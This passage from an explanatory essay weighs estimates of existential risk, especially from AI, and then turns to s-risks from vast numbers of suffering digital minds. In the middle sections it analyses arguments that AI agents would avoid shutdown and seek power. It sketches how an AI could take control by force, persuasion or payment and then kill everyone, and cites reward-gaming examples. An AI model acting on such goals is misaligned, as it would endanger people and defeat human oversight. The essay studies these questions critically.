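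The doomsday argument, which Leslie relied on, tries to get around the missing record by treating each of us as a random member of all the humans who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born. There is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5% of all humans, in which case the total will be at most 20 times 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (Bischoff, 2026) revived this form of the argument, in which humanity would reach that total in about 17,100 years at current birth rates. The same reasoning gives a 10% chance that you are among the last tenth, in which case fewer than 13 billion births remain, or about a century's worth. The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) presented the calculation as a new study, but the physicist Brandon Carter proposed the idea behind it in 1983. The main objection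 is that nobody knows which group we are supposed to be random members of. *Homo sapiens*, every human-like species, and everyone who has ever thought about the doomsday argument are all candidates, and each gives a different answer. The calculation also ignores everything we know about actual dangers. According to a survey of the rebuttals in Scientific American, many people suspect a trick but can't agree on where it is. An argument this disputed shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

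That leaves judgement about particular causes, and for Ord's total the judgement that matters most is the one about AI.

### The one in ten for AI

Ord gave about a one in two chance that AI better than humans at almost every task would arrive within the century, and about a one in five chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives his figure of one in ten for AI. Someone who is now nearly certain that such AI will arrive, but agrees with Ord about everything else, should double that figure to one in five, which would raise the total risk from about 18% to about 27%.

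The one in five needs an argument, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote out the most detailed version in 2021. It has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that make plans and pursue goals (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
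3. Building aligned agents is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the third and fourth premises. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all want it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that this doesn't mean agents will seize it. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument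 works only if AI agents want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

One reason to expect this is that training often goes wrong. An agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a language model understands what people want. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

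This is weak evidence. A model that intended to take power would have given the same answer, and Thorstad points out that such a system would have no reason to reveal its plans. In his 2024 talk, Ord also thought that language models had largely solved the problem of getting AI to know about ethics, but not the separate problem of getting it to care.

Thorstad is more convincing about attempts to prove that AI will seek power. The best known is a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Suppose an agent can either enter one of two rooms, each containing several states it can move between, or shut down and stay in a single state forever. If we assign a reward to each state and shuffle the rewards, the best ones end up in the rooms in most shuffles, because the rooms contain more states. So for "most" sets of goals, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

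Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most sets of goals now favour Dreamland, which would mean that we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever agent would see these states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want. Training also doesn't pick goals at random. Most people would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. An agent can also avoid being switched off without trying to take over the world.

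So the theorem doesn't show that trained AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power, but that doesn't make such power-seeking unlikely. The claim Thorstad attacks also covers a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power, and thousands of companies and governments may be running such systems. Thorstad could fairly answer that the burden of proof is on whoever gives a probability. Carlsmith gives his third and fourth premises a combined probability of 26%. Someone who finds the arguments for them so poor that 2.6% seems more reasonable would get an overall probability of about 0.5%.

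Other sceptics doubt that an AI could cause human extinction. According to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would do so only if it killed virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), described how a small team at RAND, an American research institute, looked for ways an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

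They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places that would burn best, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Diseases worried them more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had cut themselves off, and keep itself running without people to maintain its power stations. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

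The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that Vermeer's team should have first considered how an AI could take control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI could likewise take control by force, persuasion or paying people to help. If it then wanted to kill everyone, it could take as long as it liked and use any means it chose. The group also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that a RAND team had thought of.

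One commenter accused the group of changing the question, since RAND had asked only about extinction, and another wanted a concrete example of a method RAND had missed. The reply offers a route to extinction, but every step depends on the AI first winning control and then wanting everyone dead. The difference between takeover and extinction also affects how to read Ord's table, which could count a permanent AI takeover even if people survived it. Vermeer's argument is therefore a reason to think AI is less likely to kill everyone than to cause a catastrophe, but it gives little reason to lower Ord's estimate of one in ten.

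## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments find, and how far can they be trusted?

Ord's and Carlsmith's figures for AI each come from one person's judgement. Asking many people might cancel out individual quirks, and since 2008 researchers have tried this with conference guests, specialists, proven forecasters, the public and, most recently, AI systems. The typical answers for human extinction by 2100, from any cause, run from 1% to 19%. But in one experiment the public's typical answer dropped from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers asked differently.

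### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, guests at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Cause | Kills at least a billion people | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
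| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Any cause** | – | **19%** |

Respondents gave their highest risk estimate to both superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, which would be built atom by atom. Neither existed, so respondents had to rely on arguments alone. Twelve years later, Ord grouped nanotechnology with several other dangers and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance.

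The respondents thought AI was as likely to cause extinction as to kill a billion people, as if any AI that killed a billion would be sure to kill the rest. They thought nuclear war was only a tenth as likely to cause extinction as to kill a billion people.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also suspected that people had judged dangers by how easily each came to mind. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also more likely than most to worry about them.

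A 2016 report and a 2018 Vox article both cited the 19% figure anyway, according to a forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. The post's author had settled on 10% after reading these sources, but admitted that the best available support for that number was an informal survey.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters usually improve by finding out how wrong they were. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find earlier events that tell us much about the long run. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had popularised the word "superforecaster" for a small group of volunteers who were consistently more accurate than their peers, but they had shown this only on questions looking no more than about two years ahead.

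The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both while working in teams.

For questions about the next few years, the organisers could wait and see who was right. For questions about 2100, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will predict. If everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best way to guess their answer is to think carefully too. But the method also rewards people for matching the crowd when it is wrong. People who do well at it tend to be good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they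 are also good at long-range forecasting. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the figures for single causes come from the tournament's detailed results.

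| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But their extinction forecasts differed by a similar ratio for both risks, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

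Participants who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from biological threats and nuclear war as high. These dangers have little in common technically, so the estimates may reflect how fragile a person thinks the world is as well as what they know about each danger.

The superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI is the biggest threat, but disagreed sharply about what comes second. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, but in Ord's table engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that seems more likely to raise his figure for nuclear war than to lower it.

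### Why the two groups did not converge

The organisers hoped that the experts would contribute knowledge, the superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups would end up agreeing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not agree and that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the continued disagreement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, because two careful people who share their evidence for four months should move closer together. The disagreement is less puzzling if people look for evidence that they are already right, especially when no one can prove them wrong for 78 years. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI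 made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

There may be simpler reasons too. Participants discussed difficult questions in written comments, often with people they knew only by username. One said that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another thought the organisers should have focused the discussion on a few points of real disagreement, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading it over too many questions.

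The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. A wide gap was to be expected given how the participants were chosen, but it shows that well-informed people can differ by that much.

### Who took part

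The experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement hear a lot about existential risk. Some of the experts entered the field because they were already worried, so we can't assume their expertise caused their worry. But someone who looks into a danger and finds it real also has a good reason to join the people working on it.

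The experts were also much more likely to drop out, with 51% leaving compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the results suggested that experts who spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas, while for superforecasters such debates are a normal hobby. Nobody has tested this suggestion, but if it is right, the 6% estimate comes from an unusual set of experts.

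There are also doubts about the superforecasters. One participant thought the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster without good reason, and recalled a teammate who believed humanity could go extinct only if God decided to end the world.

The reading material may have influenced everyone. The notes on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. A person with no firm view would probably choose a number close to that, and the AI experts' median was 3%.

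### What newer surveys add

Since the tournament, researchers have run several more surveys about AI. Their results look easy to compare, but they asked about different events.

The largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

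The question had no deadline, and it included disempowerment, which people could survive. A researcher who was certain that AI would take control in 2300 and keep humans comfortable but powerless could have answered 100%. So the 5% isn't directly comparable with the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, who were asked only about extinction by 2100.

The newest forecasts from human experts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the institute surveys repeatedly. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, it asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of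 AI causing a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last figure is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe that just met the definition would leave nearly nine-tenths of humanity alive. The extinction risk within that 10% depends on how often such a catastrophe would kill everyone. In 2022 the superforecasters put AI catastrophe at 2.13% and AI extinction at 0.38%, so they thought fewer than one in five AI catastrophes would kill everyone. The Oxford guests of 2008 thought an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Applying these two ratios to the 10% gives an extinction risk of from just under 2% to 10%.

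The panel's experts disagreed about this too. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public said 35% and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters aren't always the least worried about AI.

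In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report on 17 threats to health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission thought two of them had "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. It also excluded mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules) because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to estimate the danger.

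Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced the commission's estimates for extinction by AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 tournament. Treating the commission's report as a second source for these estimates would therefore count the same people twice, although Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, called it the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of extinction this century from current data. The tournament also asked about AI-caused extinction in general, not just extinction from malicious use.

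In his own survey, from November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI researchers' question, word for word, five times each. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much the same text, including published estimates of this risk. In fact, 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Answers from 241 models are therefore closer to one opinion repeated 241 times than to 241 independent opinions. Kauk also thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, and worries that they could give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

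One of Kauk's results is harder to explain by repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or just better recall of the literature warning about it. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher possible maximum.

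### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of the American public show how unstable estimates of extinction risk can be. Coleman and Caviola (2023) found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction this century from any cause. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported a median of about 15% for extinction by 2100 from AI alone, although the most common answer was about 1%. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, but the surveys used different samples and wording, and most people have probably never had to put a number on either risk.

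The Forecasting Research Institute tested this more directly alongside its tournament by asking 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to what the specialists said.

The researchers then asked people from the same sample again. This time they first listed ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and had respondents answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction, which had been 750,000 times higher in the first round, fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

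One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of the numbers from 1 to 99. Someone who believes that extinction is extremely unlikely but possible says 1% or 2%, because 0.00001% doesn't come naturally. Another explanation is that the list of rare events lowered the answers. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The lower figure isn't more accurate just because the question behind it looks more careful. At the highest extinction rate that fossils suggest for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, an ordinary species would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying out between 2022 and 2100. An estimate of 1 in 15 million would make humans about 2,000 times safer than that, even though they have nuclear weapons. It seems more likely that most respondents had no settled estimate and that the way the question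 was asked largely determined their answers.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought a change of format would affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the effect on the public was so large that even a tiny fraction of it would matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' estimate by a factor of only ten, their 6% would become 0.6%.

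### How accurate were the forecasters?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI. This is the probability each had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
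|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By contrast, both the superforecasters and the experts overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

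Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the educated public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the typical forecaster did worse than two very simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that current trends will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen.

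It is hard to learn about extinction from forecasters' short-range accuracy, because someone who always predicted "no change" would be right about humanity's survival every year except the year it went extinct.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the short-range questions to judge whose long-range estimates to believe. But the most accurate forecasters gave about the same extinction risks as the least accurate, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 6%. The sample is small, with only 38 questions, and more will have answers in 2030.

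The errors about AI bear on one part of the dispute, because the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction by AI depended partly on expecting slow progress. In 2022 they gave only a 1% chance that by 2030 Bostrom would say that AI with general, human-level ability existed, while the experts gave 9%. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put extinction by AI at about 0.2%, but raised this to about 1% on the assumption that such AI would arrive by 2070. For anyone who trusts their judgement but is now confident that such AI will arrive by then, 1% is the more relevant estimate. It is closer to the experts' 3%, but still only a third of it.

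### Would a better method help?

Surveys and tournaments are only two of the ways to estimate these risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rated each method from "very low" to "high" on four criteria: how well it uses the evidence, how it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could use it, and whether the results would help policymakers.

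No method was best at everything. The doomsday argument and similar pure reasoning are easy to use but scored "very low" on the other three criteria. Beard and colleagues still thought such arguments could help people choose a starting estimate before looking at the evidence. That estimate has a large effect on the final answer here because there is little evidence, whereas in most of science so much evidence follows that the starting estimate hardly matters.

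Simple models are clearer, but their results depend heavily on their inputs. Two groups of scientists estimated the risk that research on modified flu viruses would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that someone would catch the virus in a laboratory by the chance that it would then escape, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A researcher estimating the risk of nuclear war openly chose his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

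Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods for consulting experts more often. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. They also complained that people who study existential risk keep quoting poor estimates when better ones exist. The 19% figure from the 2008 survey, which people have quoted for years, is a fair example.

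The 2022 tournament had much of what Beard and colleagues had asked for, including written reasons, several rounds, incentives and a mixture of specialists and generalists. Its medians therefore deserve more attention than an informal poll at a conference. But it ended with two estimates, one six times the other. A good procedure can make people take more care and hear opposing arguments, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has.

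### Should people state a number at all?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned the same day, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anderson pointed out that Hubinger's ten-year estimate was more than three times what the tournament's AI experts had given for the rest of the century.

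The deadline soon changed as the estimate spread. The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), made it about six years earlier. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) made the same change a few lines after quoting Hubinger correctly. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% risk by September 2036 would be only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

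Shendruk mainly objected to the number itself, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts use physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She didn't think surveys helped, because combining baseless numbers gives another baseless number.

This last point is too strong. The institute found that the median of the tournament's forecasts was a good deal more accurate on the 38 questions than a typical individual. Averaging works when people know different things and make different mistakes. It doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares, which are the main worry with extinction forecasts.

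Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, was more concerned with how the public hears such a claim. When the head of alignment science says 10%, most people assume it is an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's, but epidemiologists have earlier outbreaks to study and tested mechanisms to draw on. Gold accepts that people can use probabilities privately to keep track of their beliefs. He also agrees that AI workers should warn the public about serious dangers, but wants them to do so without giving a number.

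A week after Hubinger's post, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced the letter without giving any probability. He argued that mathematicians could see for themselves how fast AI was developing, and that people should be very worried. People with links to the AI industry could not sign the letter, which answers Shendruk's suspicion that talk of extinction serves the industry.

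In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these estimates to set policy. They accept that waiting for proof of an existential risk may mean waiting until it is too late. But governments have to choose which dangers to spend money on, and they give little attention to some, such as an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability the forecaster can't justify gives a government no reason to put AI ahead of anything else.

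One reason to state probabilities as numbers is that words are vaguer. Shendruk's article lists the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, at "above 0%" and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%. Both could truthfully say that AI might kill everyone, and a reader who heard only those words would think they agreed. Numbers can also be vague if nobody says what they measure. The same list gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10–25% for human extinction, but according to Anderson his 25% was the chance that things would go "really, really badly".

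Refusing to give a number also doesn't avoid the need to judge the risk. A company that builds a powerful AI system, or a government that lets it, is acting as if the danger were low enough to accept. If someone in charge privately believes that the chance of killing everyone is above 10%, the public would surely want to know, even if the belief is poorly supported. That seems a good reason to publish Hubinger's estimate as a record of what Hubinger believes, but not to treat 10% as a measurement of the risk.

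Forecasters do have some evidence to work from. They often begin with a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one they want to predict. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used many of these to estimate the risk of extinction caused by human-level AI by 2070. His starting estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases he used and how he combined them. He concluded that concern about AI doesn't depend on speculation, and that most reference classes don't support a risk above 50%.

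Working towards a number is also valuable, whatever it turns out to be. *Will AI end everything?* is a talk that goes through the reasoning behind one person's estimate. The speaker found that listeners mostly thanked them for the feeling that they could think about the question themselves and didn't have to defer to others.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to do this in public in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he would conclude. He asked whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look at his baby grandson without making a big effort to prevent it.

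Gowers describes the debate as a stack of layers, with the objections that occur to people immediately at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and the replies to those replies above that. His own main objection had been that an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill us. He came to see this as a bottom-layer argument, the kind that makes people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. He wants people who dismiss the risk to learn the replies and see whether they can answer them, but he is too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk himself.

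This is more useful than another number in a table because readers can find the step they disagree with. Carlsmith's six premises have the same advantage, but Hubinger gives only a one-line estimate, so readers can only decide how much to trust Hubinger.

Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. The result is the same whether the risk starts at 1% or at 50%. It depends on how much their work would lower the risk, and none of these surveys included a question about that.

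## How could technology produce suffering on a vast scale?

People who worry about extinction can point to weapons and diseases that already exist. Nobody has ever seen suffering on the scale of an s-risk, so people who worry about that have to explain how it could happen at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Technology multiplies what people can do, whether they use it to help or to harm.
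2. It has already multiplied suffering where the victims had no power.
3. Space settlement and computing could raise the number of minds by many orders of magnitude.
4. Nothing guarantees that whoever controls those minds will care about them.

If all four are true, technology could one day cause far more suffering than has ever existed.

Technology increases what people can do, for good or ill. Baumann (2017), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, notes that people live longer and have eradicated diseases, but that industrial technology also gave them chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and total war. Greater power alone is weak evidence of future suffering, because people don't do everything they are able to do. The argument also needs a reason to think that people would use their new powers in ways that cause suffering, and Baumann finds one in farming.

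### The precedent of factory farming

In 2012 people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food, nearly ten for every human alive. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) takes this figure from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. The count includes livestock but not fish, and the yearly total has grown since.

Almost no one who buys the meat wants the animals to suffer. People want cheap food, and crowding animals together in miserable conditions is the cheapest way to produce it. The animals can't bargain, vote or leave. Baumann concludes that "technological capacity plus indifference" is enough to cause enormous suffering without any malice. Sotala and Gloor give a human example, the transatlantic slave trade. Advances in seafaring made it possible, and traders shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

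Technology has also done people a great deal of good, and most people want more happiness and less suffering. Althaus and Gloor accept both points in their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but think that technology's record for animals is negative. That is disputable, because cities and fields have replaced habitats where wild animals lived and suffered, so the total amount of animal suffering may have fallen. Baumann replies that any such reduction was an accidental side effect, and so is weak evidence about what future technology will do. But he also describes the suffering on factory farms as a side effect, so his reasoning would discount his own best evidence too.

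Farming is therefore poor evidence that technology increases suffering overall. But the argument depends only on people tolerating a huge amount of suffering in beings they care little about when this makes something cheaper, and farming is much better evidence of that.

Baumann considers factory farming itself far too small to count as an s-risk. Something like it would need enormously more victims to become one.

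### How large could the numbers get?

Tomasik, who first drafted *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2011, uses energy to explain how suffering could grow. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and most of that never reaches a plant. A civilisation that collected most of a star's energy could run far more computation than biology does. If some of that computation had experiences, multiplying it would probably multiply suffering, unless suffering was extremely rare.

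Even a small share of such a population could outnumber all the animals on farms today. Suppose that:

- one star's whole output powers computers that run 10²⁵ digital minds at a time, which is the number per star in Bostrom's 2003 estimate;
- these minds have experiences;
- one in a billion of them suffers as badly as an animal on a factory farm, all year round;
- equally intense suffering counts equally in a digital mind and in a chicken;
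- 100 billion farmed animals suffer each year, which allows for growth since 2012, and each of them suffers for the whole year.

The last assumption exaggerates the suffering on farms, since most farmed animals are chickens that live for only a few weeks. The number of suffering digital minds is:

10²⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁶

That is 100,000 times the number of farmed animals. With only one mind in a billion suffering, one year around a single star would contain as much suffering as 100,000 years of farming at today's rate.

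The result changes a great deal if the computers have less energy.

| Energy for the computers | Digital minds | Suffering minds (one in a billion) | Compared with farmed animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star's whole output | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 100,000 times as many |
| 1/100,000 of that | 10²⁰ | 10¹¹ | The same number |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 million | 1/20,000 as many |

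If humanity never left the Earth, about one digital mind in 50,000 would have to suffer to match the scale of suffering on today's farms, even if computers used all the planet's sunlight. If digital minds are impossible, matching that scale would take far more stars. With ten billion human settlers around each star, one in a billion is ten people per star, so it would take ten billion stars. The argument therefore relies heavily on digital minds and is strongest when they are combined with space settlement.

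The suffering in the first row of the table would be an s-risk if it lasted long enough or spread to enough stars. Sotala and Gloor distinguish an s-risk from a "net suffering outcome", in which people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones. Predicting a net suffering outcome is a much stronger claim about the future, and the calculation doesn't require it.

### Why might nobody protect these minds?

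Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space on a massive scale could probably also give its inhabitants lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor replied that a civilisation with this ability might not use it. When they wrote, for example, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food went to waste.

Digital minds may also be harder to sympathise with than hungry people. Baumann expects many of them to be very alien to us, and we have no reliable way to detect whether a system unlike a human brain has experiences. For thousands of years, many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise that animals have experiences.

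Unlike a chicken, a digital mind might be able to argue its own case in fluent English, and people may then be too ready to sympathise. In *Applied ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2025) describes the most immediate danger as widespread false belief that AI systems are conscious, and suggests forbidding language models to call themselves "I". But too much sympathy for some systems wouldn't protect all of them. People could campaign for a friendly chatbot that feels nothing and ignore a suffering program that controls a warehouse and never speaks to anyone.

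### Suffering as a by-product

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides risks of suffering on a vast scale, or s-risks, into three types. Incidental s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of someone pursuing another goal. Agential s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that the most likely s-risks may be ones nobody has thought of, just as no medieval scholar could have predicted the atomic bomb.

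Factory farming is the model for incidental s-risks. Suppose companies train AI workers by penalising their mistakes, without wanting them to suffer. If the workers are complex enough, the penalties might hurt. If pain makes them learn faster, companies that use it will undercut those that don't. Copying a worker costs almost nothing, so a successful design could soon have billions of copies.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) expects that artificial suffering will become commercially attractive if it makes AI systems learn faster, for example by giving them a motive they can't switch off. Because nobody can yet calculate the risk of a "suffering explosion", he wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

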